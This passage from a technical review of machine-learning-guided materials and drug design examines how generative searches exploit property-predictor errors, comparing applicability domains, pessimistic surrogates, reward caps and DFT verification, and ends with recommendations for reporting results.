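Each predictor needs its own threshold because each has its own training data. If the domains were merged, a molecule could qualify by resembling the data for one property while being unlike anything in the data for another. With separate domains, strict thresholds may leave no molecule that satisfies all of them, while loose ones let unreliable predictions through, and the right balance is hard to know in advance.

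DyRAMO therefore searches for the thresholds as well. It runs a complete molecular design with one combination of thresholds, then grades the result by

(S₁(ρ₁) · S₂(ρ₂) · … · Sₙ(ρₙ))^(1/n) × R

Here Sᵢ converts a threshold into a desirability between 0 and 1, and R is the average reward of the top 10% of molecules. Lowering a threshold may raise R but lowers the first factor. Three properties with 80 possible thresholds each give 512,000 combinations. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial, searched these in 40 design runs, the first ten of them random.

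Yoshizawa and colleagues tested DyRAMO on inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. They wanted molecules that inhibit EGFR strongly, resist breakdown by the body and pass through cell membranes. The tuned thresholds were 0.66 for inhibition, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. Guided tuning reached a grade of about 0.38, while random tuning stayed between 0 and 0.2.

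With these thresholds, the search produced molecules that had high predicted values and contained a chemical group typical of known EGFR inhibitors. Without the thresholds, the predicted values also rose, but the molecules drifted far from the training data and looked unlike known inhibitors. Yoshizawa and colleagues call this reward hacking. It probably is, but the study includes no new measurements of the molecules' properties, so the evidence is only that the molecules are unfamiliar.

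Two rediscovery tests provide better evidence that the restricted search finds useful molecules. When Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, DyRAMO still designed one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that resembled the data for more than one property, to reduce the overlap between the domains. The search recovered some known inhibitors among the removed molecules, including strong ones. These tests are demanding in that the search had to build the molecules itself. But gefitinib could receive a reward only if the training data still contained similar molecules, so its rediscovery doesn't show that the method can find an unfamiliar kind of drug.

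The grade also doesn't measure prediction error, so a threshold of 0.66 doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. With 13 properties instead of three, most of the tuned thresholds were low, which weakens the protection. Similar molecules can also differ sharply in activity, a problem called an activity cliff, so a candidate can pass the similarity test even when its prediction is badly wrong.

Band gaps probably also differ sharply between some similar materials. Replacing one element in a semiconductor can close the gap, and the resulting metal would still share most of the semiconductor's structural features. A similarity threshold would therefore be less effective at excluding metals wrongly predicted to have a gap than at excluding unusual structures.

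DyRAMO gives unfamiliar candidates a reward of zero, the lowest possible, which steers the search away from them. The stability search in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* instead abstained from judging poorly referenced crystals, and the generator learned to produce more of them.

### A planned domain for electro-optic crystals

Datta proposes to combine an uncertainty penalty with a trusted domain in the design of electro-optic crystals, whose refractive index changes under an electric field. The design step would minimise

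L(f(x), target) + β·σ(x) + λ·P(x), for x within D

where x describes a crystal and its operating conditions, such as temperature and strain. L is the shortfall from the target and is zero once the prediction reaches it. The uncertainty σ is the spread of eight random forests that learn from resampled data. P penalises unbalanced charge, unsuitable symmetry and impractical synthesis. D is the domain in which the predictor has passed a test on materials left out of its training. Datta labels this design loop as planned, so there are no results yet.

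A material passes the test that defines D if the predictor does better on it than guessing the average of the other materials' values. This test would exclude some crystals with fairly accurate predictions and admit others with poor ones. Lithium niobate, a standard material for optical modulators, fails even though its typical error is only about a factor of 2.2. Aluminium nitride passes with a typical error of about a factor of 7, because guessing the average works even worse for it. A limit on the error itself would be safer.

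### Discoveries outside the domain

The main objection to applicability domains is that the best new materials may be unlike any known ones. Jilkar, Nath and Mesbah (2026), in *GEM-x*, argue that finding novel crystals requires going beyond the regions represented in the training data. They built a generator to explore more widely and compared it with ADiT, a leading generator, using DFT to judge stability. Of the crystals GEM-x generated, 12.3% were unique, novel and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, compared with 9.6% for ADiT.

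The gain came entirely from crystals slightly above the hull. Excluding those leaves 1.9% for GEM-x and 2.5% for ADiT, so the wider search found somewhat fewer strictly stable crystals. The comparison also covers only stability and involves no property predictor. It supports the claim that unfamiliar crystals can be worth finding, but a predictor could still be wrong about their band gaps.

The objection is weaker when the domain depends on structure rather than property values. A crystal can be built from familiar parts and still have a record dielectric constant. Hua and colleagues, for example, used their predictors to find dielectric constants well above any in the training data. In the EGFR experiment, some of DyRAMO's molecules also lay in regions of chemical space that the training molecules did not cover, although each was similar enough to at least one training molecule to pass the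 thresholds.

A designer could also use the domain to sort candidates instead of discarding them. Familiar crystals with high scores could continue through the loop, while unfamiliar ones would first need a calculation to check their scores. Yoshizawa and colleagues recommend running physics-based simulations for molecules with unreliable predictions and adding new data to enlarge the domain.

### Training the predictor to be pessimistic

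Researchers in offline optimisation, which searches for the best design using only a fixed set of past results, often build caution into the predictor. The best-known early example is conservative objective models, from 2021. The method first fits an ordinary predictor and follows its gradient for a few steps from known designs to reach designs with suspiciously high predictions. It then fits the predictor again with an extra term that penalises high predictions for those designs. The new predictions should rise less steeply as the search moves away from the data.

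Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, point out that penalising designs during training corrects only the region that the first few search steps reach. A search that runs longer or moves differently can leave that region. This would be a particular concern for crystals, because a generator can jump to a new composition without passing through any of the penalised designs.

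Two more recent methods try to make the predictor less erratic everywhere. In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the sensitivity of a predictor is the probability that a random change d to its weights w shifts its average prediction on the training data by at least α:

Pr( |h(w + d) − h(w)| ≥ α )

Here h is the average prediction. Training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of this sensitivity, while a second process searches for the kind of random change that maximises it. Among predictors that fit the data equally well, the method therefore favours the one whose predictions depend least on the exact weights.

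The 2025 method considers the worst change instead of a random one. For small changes, the shift in h is approximately the gradient of h with respect to the weights, multiplied by d. If the length of d is at most b, the largest possible shift is therefore about

b · ‖∇h(w)‖

and training keeps this quantity below a set limit. The argument for doing so assumes that some set of weights near the fitted ones would reproduce the true function. If predictions vary little among all nearby sets of weights, the fitted predictor must then be close to the truth. Dao and colleagues report that adding this limit to existing optimisers improved their results by up to 9.6%.

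The assumption fails when the model can't represent the truth. In the example by Bastani and colleagues, a straight line through the origin predicts that the highest setting is best, although the true value there is zero. The gradient of the line's average prediction with respect to its slope is the average setting, whatever the slope is. Limiting the gradient therefore can't improve the line, and the search would still pick the highest setting. Neural networks are much more flexible, but their shared blind spots pose a similar problem.

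Both methods also limit sensitivity to the weights rather than to the design, so they don't directly prevent the prediction from climbing steeply as a search changes a crystal. Because they average over the training data first, a rise in the prediction for some crystals can cancel a fall for others.

### Testing the methods on superconductors

Design-Bench, a standard collection of offline optimisation tasks, includes one on materials. The aim is to find a superconductor with the highest possible critical temperature, below which it conducts electricity without resistance. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) used this and four other tasks to test whether more accurate predictors lead to better designs.

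In one study, researchers trained five kinds of predictor, including conservative objective models, with eight random seeds each. They compared each predictor's squared error on high-scoring designs held out of the training data with the quality of the designs that a gradient search found using that predictor. The rank correlation between low error and good designs was only 0.23 on a robot-design task. It was −0.24 on a task with short DNA sequences and also negative on the superconductor task, where predictors with smaller errors on unfamiliar materials tended to produce slightly worse designs.

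A measure of ranking correlated better with design quality, at 0.64 on the robot task and 0.52 on the DNA task. It is the share of the k designs with the highest predictions that are among the k truly best, averaged over all values of k. Tan and colleagues therefore train predictors to rank designs correctly instead of matching their values. They report better results than 20 existing methods across the benchmark, and they say that regularisation and ensembles have not eliminated the overrating of unfamiliar designs.

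A correct ranking is enough to find the best design, but the ranking must also be correct for the designs that the search creates. A predictor that ranks known superconductors perfectly could still rank an absurd composition above all of them.

The benchmark's scores are a weaker test than they appear. A search can propose a composition that nobody has made, and no general formula gives its critical temperature, so the "true" score for the superconductor task almost certainly comes from another learned model. A high score would then show that a design satisfies two models, which may share errors, but not that the material would superconduct at a high temperature. The chemistry benchmark for logP has the same weakness.

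Results on Design-Bench are also usually for the best design in a batch, commonly of 128. A method can score well if one design is good and the predictor overrates the other 127. This may be acceptable for a laboratory that can test all 128, but the score is a poor measure of how often the search exploits the predictor.

### Capping the reward

Uncertainty penalties, domains and pessimistic predictors all require some way of identifying unreliable predictions. A cap doesn't, because it limits how much any prediction can earn. Hsu and colleagues convert a predicted quantity x into a score between 0 and 1 with a ramp:

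Φ(x; a, b) = (x − a)/(b − a), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The score is zero up to a and rises in a straight line to 1 at b. In this notation, SPARC's dielectric reward, the smaller of its tensor and gap scores, is

r = min[ Φ(q; 0, 0.20), Φ(E; 0.3, 0.8) ]

where q is the measure of the dielectric tensor's shape and E is the predicted gap in eV.

An unbounded product behaves very differently. Consider an insulator search with one ramp for the gap, from 2 to 4 eV, and another for the dielectric constant, from 10 to 30:

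| Crystal | Predicted gap (eV) | Predicted dielectric constant | Product (eV) | Smaller ramp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions | 3.5 | 25 | 88 | 0.75 |
| Dielectric constant ten times too high | 2.2 | 200 | 440 | 0.10 |
| Gap 1.2 eV too wide | 3.7 | 30 | 111 | 0.85 |

The product ranks the crystal with the tenfold error far above the others. That crystal's capped score is almost zero, because a dielectric constant of 200 scores no higher than one of 30 and the narrow gap determines the result. But the crystal whose predicted gap is 1.2 eV too wide scores higher than the accurately predicted one under both rewards. With its true gap of 2.5 eV, its capped score would be only 0.25.

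A cap therefore removes the gain from extreme errors but leaves the gain from moderate ones. Moderate errors are more common, and they can be enough to make a metal look useful. SPARC's solar reward is

r = 0.8 · Φ(η; 0, 0.35) + 0.2 · T(E)

where η is the predicted efficiency, and T falls in a straight line from 1 at a gap of 1.3 eV to 0 at 0.3 and 2.3 eV. A metal with a falsely predicted gap of 1.3 eV and a predicted efficiency of 30% scores 0.89 out of 1. No cap could exclude it, because its predictions look exactly like those of a good solar absorber. The cap on efficiency has no effect at all, since it lies at 35% and the theoretical limit for this type of cell is about 34%. This helps explain how most of the solar candidates could turn out to be metals or nearly so under a bounded reward.

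The solar reward is also a weighted sum, so a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. *CrystalReasoner* (2026) describes a crystal generator that also has a weighted-sum reward but limits this effect by calculating the energy above the hull only for crystals that pass structural and chemical checks. All others get zero for stability. *CrystalReasoner* acknowledges that the search could still exploit crystals whose energy the potential underestimates, since such crystals can pass the checks.

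DyRAMO also multiplies its properties but keeps each factor between 0 and 1, so multiplication is not itself the problem. Cao and Wang could have applied a ramp to each factor before multiplying.

A low cap limits how much prediction errors can raise the score, but it also removes the incentive to find exceptional materials. MatInvent's reward for insulators, for example, gave no extra credit for products above 250 eV, although DFT later put four of its crystals above 400 eV. A narrow ramp up to the cap turns a small prediction error into a large change in score, while a wide one lets the search gain more from overestimates before it reaches the cap.

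## Verifying candidates by first-principles calculation

A capped or penalised reward still comes from a predictor, so even the highest score only estimates what DFT would give. Checking a candidate takes several calculations, each of which can rule it out for a different reason. Researchers can run these calculations once, after the search, or feed the results back into the search.

### Checking one candidate

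Chen and colleagues describe a full set of these calculations. The calculations use the Materials Project's settings, including the PBE functional and the +U correction, so a candidate's energy can be compared with the database energies of known phases.

The check starts by relaxing the candidate with forces from DFT instead of an interatomic potential. Chen and colleagues relax each crystal twice in a row. The second pass helps because the first changes the size of the cell, and the functions that represent the electrons depend on that size. If the atoms move a long way during relaxation, the predictor scored a crystal that doesn't exist in that form. Running the predictor again on the relaxed structure takes almost no time and helps locate the error. If the new prediction matches DFT, the error came from the original structure; otherwise, it came from the predictor. Relaxation is slow because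 DFT has to recalculate the electrons after every move.

One more calculation at the final positions gives the compound's energy, which is used to compute its energy above the hull. This adds little computation if a database already holds the energies of the competing phases. The result can overturn the claim that the compound is stable, as it probably did for many of Cao and Wang's candidates.

The third step recomputes the band gap. The highest filled electron state and the lowest empty one can have different wavevectors, and a calculation that samples too few wavevectors may miss one of them and overestimate the gap. To reduce this risk, the protocol keeps the charge density fixed and computes the states both on a dense grid and along high-symmetry lines. This usually takes less time than the relaxation, and it can show that a supposed insulator is a metal.

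Only candidates that still have a gap should go on to the dielectric calculation. Density functional perturbation theory then gives the dielectric tensor as

ε_ij = ε∞_ij + (4π/V) · Σ S_m,ij / ω_m²

where i and j are directions, ε∞ is the electronic part and V is the volume of the cell. The sum runs over the vibrations m in which every cell moves alike. Each has a frequency ω_m and a strength S_m,ij, which measures how strongly it couples to the field. Chen and colleagues average the three diagonal entries to get a single constant.

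The first-principles calculation can contradict the predicted dielectric constant, and the vibrational frequencies can also show that the structure is unstable. If the squared frequency ω_m² of a vibrational mode m is negative, the atoms would lower their energy by moving along that mode. The structure is then not a local energy minimum, and its calculated dielectric constant is meaningless.

The steps differ greatly in computing time. In CrystalGym, Govindarajan and colleagues' training environment, one band gap calculation on a small, unrelaxed crystal takes about 20 seconds. When Chen and colleagues use DFT during a search, they allow up to two hours per task, including relaxation. A dielectric calculation can take hundreds of processor-hours.

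Running the gap calculation first saves computation only if the gap predictor is the unreliable one. That calculation would have removed most of SPARC's solar candidates but very few of MatInvent's insulators, which mostly failed on the dielectric constant.

### DFT only at the end

When DFT is run only after the search, the search can exploit any error in the predictor. The DFT check then removes the candidates that the predictor overrated, but the effort of finding them is still wasted. MatInvent's insulator search used up to 7,680 predictions. The overrated crystals among its high scorers also trained the generator, and discarding them at the end doesn't undo that training.

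The waste also shows in the number of calculations per success. Chen and colleagues checked about 12 crystals for each one that met all three targets, and Riebesell and colleagues checked about 17 for each one with a product above 240 eV. These rates are still good if such materials are rare, but each overrated crystal uses a DFT calculation that could have gone to a crystal further down the ranking. Good materials that the predictor underrates are never checked.

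### DFT as the reward

MatInvent avoids predictor error in two single-property tasks by using DFT to compute the reward. One task targets a band gap of 3.0 eV and the other a high magnetic density (magnetic moment per unit volume). In each round, DFT evaluates 16 crystals that have passed the stability and novelty filter, so 100 rounds take 1,600 calculations. These calculations run in parallel on a separate cluster to save time.

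Chen and colleagues compared the fine-tuned generator with MatterGen, which they steered towards the same targets by training it on labelled crystals. With 250 DFT calculations each, the fine-tuned generator yielded 43 new, stable crystals within 0.1 eV of the target gap, and MatterGen yielded 11. For magnetic density, the counts were 27 and 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

MatInvent reportedly needed 26 times fewer DFT calculations than MatterGen for the gap task and 378 times fewer for the magnetic task, because MatterGen learned from 42,000 and 605,000 labelled crystals, respectively. The practical reduction is smaller because those labels already existed. A generator trained on labels can also target any gap, while MatInvent needs another 1,600 calculations for each new target.

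Even with a DFT reward, the search can still exploit other parts of the loop. MatterSim, an interatomic potential, still filters out crystals it predicts to be too unstable to score. If an unstable crystal with a DFT gap of 3.0 eV passes this filter, the search earns full reward for it and learns to generate more like it. The search can also exploit errors in DFT itself and any flaw in the figure of merit.

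Failed calculations also need a rule, and the generator can learn to exploit a poor one. Chen and colleagues delete crystals whose calculation fails or exceeds two hours, but count the attempt towards the budget. This resembles the abstention that led another search to single-element crystals. It is probably safer here because MatInvent trains only on high scorers and doesn't push the generator away from low ones, so deleted crystals gain no advantage over the rest. But a time limit still favours materials that are quick to calculate.

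Dielectric constants are harder to verify. The insulator search would have needed up to 7,680 dielectric calculations at 100 processor-hours each, or about 770,000 processor-hours in total.

### When a correct reward still leads to metals

The results from CrystalGym are less encouraging. Its learning program starts with an empty cubic lattice and chooses an element for each site in turn. When the lattice is full, DFT computes the gap E, and the reward is

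exp(−(E − E_target)²)

or −1 if the calculation fails. More than 20% of the gap calculations fail, and many of the rest give a gap near zero. The calculations use fixed electron occupations, a setting meant for insulators, which may explain some of the failures.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to avoid failures and then settled on metals, which have no band gap. The reward formula helps explain why. With a target gap of 1.12 eV, a metal scores 0.29, so replacing a failure with a metal gains 1.29, while replacing the metal with a perfect semiconductor gains only another 0.71. Metals were also much easier to find. With a target of 2 eV, a metal scores only 0.02, but PPO almost never found a gap above 1.5 eV to learn from.

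The search got stuck. This isn't reward hacking, since DFT computed the score and a metal's low score was correct. DQN and Rainbow, two algorithms that explore more, came close to the target for some lattices. In the hardest test, which trained on five lattices at once with a target of 2 eV, only a few runs produced any crystal with a band gap. Many of the crystals also had positive formation energies, because the reward didn't include stability.

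MatInvent reached its target gap with a DFT reward, so CrystalGym's difficulties probably come largely from its set-up. MatInvent starts from a generator that has already learned from known crystals, and it relaxes every structure before computing the gap. CrystalGym's standard algorithms learn chemistry from the reward alone, on lattices that stay fixed. But when Govindarajan and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model with the same kind of reward, frequent failures and zero gaps again kept it from learning.

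### DFT results as new training data

A compromise is to let a predictor supply the reward and retrain it on DFT results as the search proceeds. In *Crystal Design Amidst Noisy DFT Signals*, Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this for band gaps by updating the reward predictor during reinforcement learning. Their search programs trained well on learned rewards but failed to converge when the rewards came from DFT. They suggest this is because DFT resolves the electronic states too noisily. However, training well on a learned reward does not show that the reward is correct, because a search can easily optimize a smooth prediction whether or not it is accurate.

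Between updates, a search can exploit the current predictor's errors. Retraining removes some of them, and the search then moves towards those that remain. The number of updates therefore matters as well as the number of calculations. Checking 20 crystals after every tenth round of a 100-round search would take 200 calculations, as many as Chen and colleagues used for their final check. No study seems to have compared these two ways of using the same number of calculations for dielectric materials.

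The choice of which crystals to verify also matters. In one experiment, Ma and Zhao started with perfect predictions for 12,000 artificial candidates and overstated some of them. Selection became reliable again after 50 to 530 corrections when they corrected the highest predictions first, but it was still unreliable after 6,400 when they corrected candidates at random. The results of a second experiment by Ma and Zhao seem at first to conflict with this.

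In the other experiment, they trained predictors from scratch and compared ways of choosing the training examples. They needed 1,800 examples to reach a set standard of reliability when they chose the candidates with the highest predictions, and 600 when they chose at random. The predictor has to learn which regions are poor as well as which are good, and top-ranked examples teach it little about lower-ranked candidates. For a materials search, this suggests retraining on a mixture of top-ranked and random crystals.

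Rejected crystals also have to stay in the data. A metal has no usable dielectric constant, so it can't be used to train the dielectric predictor. But if the designer discards it, the band gap predictor's error isn't corrected. The metal should go into the band gap data with a gap of zero.

### Which results count as evidence

Ma and Zhao propose a rule for all three uses of DFT. Predictions may decide what to evaluate next, but every certified conclusion must rest only on true evaluations. This applies to decisions to eliminate a candidate or stop the search, as well as to the values in the final results. They prove that under this rule the certified conclusions are correct with the chosen confidence however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor can waste evaluations.

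They also prove that the guarantee fails if predictions count as measurements. In their example, a predictor wrongly favours one of two candidates, and the search records its repeated predictions as data. Because these predictions agree, the estimate looks precise, and the search certifies the wrong candidate without any true evaluations.

Ma and Zhao compared checking a predictor's choices with trusting them in a search for good settings of a machine-learning algorithm. When the predictor guided the search but true evaluations judged the results, the search reached its target quality after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random search. A predictor trained only on poor settings made the search less efficient for most of its budget. When they relied on that predictor alone, the chosen setting had a predicted score of 0.43 but an actual score of 0.34.

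The rule also limits what a study can claim. A DFT calculation can confirm that a crystal's product of gap and dielectric constant exceeds 210 eV, but not that the crystal is the best of 1,000 candidates if the other 999 have only predictions. Ma and Zhao prove that certifying the best item on a fixed list requires evidence for every item, unless the designer can assume some relation between the items. Finding any candidate above a set standard is much easier. In their search for neural-network designs in the top 1%, screening with a tested predictor reduced true evaluations per success by a factor of 25. For a campaign of 100 designs, the factor was 14 after counting the predictor's training and testing.

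### Why to check the top picks

Suppose that a predictor badly overrates a fraction p of randomly chosen candidates. A pool of N candidates then contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is never more than N·p. In the worst case, the overrated candidates always outrank the others, so one of them wins whenever the pool contains any. For p = 0.1%:

| Candidates in the pool, N | N·p | Exact worst-case chance that the winner is overrated |
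|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 100% | Almost 100% |

An error that affects one candidate in 1,000 can affect the top-ranked candidate 63% of the time. A test on 100 random candidates would miss the error about 90% of the time.

Tests on random candidates can also be too pessimistic, since some of Ma and Zhao's predictors overrated random candidates but not the ones they ranked highest. It is therefore more efficient to draw many separate pools and evaluate only the candidate the predictor ranks highest in each.

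If 300 winners in a row pass, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of winners fail. To establish the same bound for pools of 1,000 by testing random candidates, the designer would have to show that p is below 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 evaluations without a failure.

A test on random candidates can give false reassurance even when it includes a safety margin. Ma and Zhao used 120 random candidates to set a lower limit that the true value should fall below at most 20% of the time. For the selected candidates, the true value fell below this limit up to 99% of the time. When they used 120 selected candidates to set the limit instead, the true value fell below it at most 15% of the time.

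None of these experiments involved materials, and current dielectric predictors would not pass a test that allows 1% failures. In a materials search, checking winners is more useful for estimating the failure rate. If 18 of 30 winners fail, the true rate is probably between 41% and 77%, which is precise enough to show that the search needs a better predictor. The winners should come from separate pools, because the top 30 crystals on a single list may be close relatives that share one error, like the seven Cs₂LiXF₆ compounds on Cao and Wang's list.

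The result also holds only while the source of candidates stays roughly the same. Ma and Zhao shifted the source by known amounts and found that the old limits became unreliable once about a fifth of the distribution had changed. Repeating the test made the limits reliable again in all 48 cases. Reinforcement learning can change a generator's output far more than this, so checks on an early batch provide little evidence about the final one.

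### Where DFT is an unreliable judge

Ma and Zhao's guarantee allows for random noise in the true evaluations, but many of DFT's errors are systematic. PBE usually underestimates gaps. If it underestimates them by 30%, a search for materials with a PBE gap of 3.0 eV will find ones with real gaps of about 4.3 eV. PBE can also give a zero gap for a real semiconductor, in which case the final check rejects a good candidate. More accurate methods exist, but Govindarajan and colleagues expect them to take orders of magnitude longer than calculations with their own settings, so these methods are more practical for checking a few final candidates than for computing a reward.

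A search that uses DFT as its reward will also tend to select DFT's errors, for the same reason it selects a predictor's. High dielectric constants are especially sensitive to errors in the vibrational frequency ω, because the ionic part depends on 1/ω². Take a crystal with an electronic part of 4 and a single vibration that adds 25, for a total of 29. If DFT underestimates the frequency by 10%, the vibration adds 31 and the total becomes 35, which would pass MatInvent's threshold of 30. Crystals with slow vibrations have the highest dielectric constants, and the same absolute error in frequency is a larger relative error for them.

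Skipping the relaxation causes another problem. In *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Walsh (2025) trained their generator, Chemeleon2, to produce crystals with a band gap of 3 eV, using a reward from a gap predictor with an average validation error of 0.26 eV. They then ran DFT on 512 generated crystals without relaxing them. Many of the calculated gaps clustered around 3 eV, but many others were close to zero. Every other method they tried gave the same excess of near-zero gaps.

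Park and Walsh attribute the zero band gaps to strained bonds and distorted surroundings, which can make filled and empty states overlap in energy. Zero gaps were much rarer among crystals that were metastable, unique and new. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because unstable compounds might also be metallic more often for chemical reasons. Relaxing the same crystals and recomputing their gaps would test the explanation directly.

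If the explanation is right, a comparison on unrelaxed crystals can make a predictor look worse than it is. Its training data probably contained mostly relaxed crystals, so a prediction of 3 eV may be close to the gap the crystal would have after relaxation. Some of the zero gaps in CrystalGym could be spurious for the same reason. Missing relaxation is less likely to explain the metals among SPARC's solar candidates, because those had been relaxed with DFT first.

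A DFT calculation on a candidate also doesn't reveal competing phases that nobody has calculated, so it could not settle the sparse-hull cases in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. Stability energies from a second potential differed from the first's by a median of only 0.015 eV per atom, so the energies were not the main problem. Prakash and colleagues recommend computing the missing phases for promising cases and treating the rest as candidates rather than discoveries. Finding those phases may take a separate structure search, which could require far more computation than the original check.

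### What a study should report

A success rate means little unless readers know which crystals went into it. A study that checks its designs with DFT should state:

- How many crystals the search scored, how it chose the ones for DFT, and whether the researchers fixed that rule before seeing any results.
- How many calculations failed or ran out of time, and how many candidates each step rejected. A crystal that DFT could not evaluate is not a success, and leaving it out of the total raises the apparent rate.
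- The predicted and DFT values for every checked crystal, including the metals and the unstable ones. A plot that leaves these out can hide the largest errors.
- The DFT functional and corrections, whether DFT relaxed the structures, and how many competing phases were available for each stability claim.
- All the DFT calculations in the project, including those for rewards and retraining. A search with a DFT reward may need few final checks because it has already run 1,600.
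- DFT values for random samples from the generator before and after fine-tuning. Fifty crystals from each would take half as many calculations as MatInvent's final check, and would show whether the real property improved along with the predicted one.

Prakash and colleagues come close to meeting this standard in their stability checks. They list every crystal they checked, including the disagreements and two that they excluded, and they separate the results by the number of reference phases. They also report the final generator's results separately, with DFT confirming 20 of 22 claims. If those 22 are representative, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 29%.
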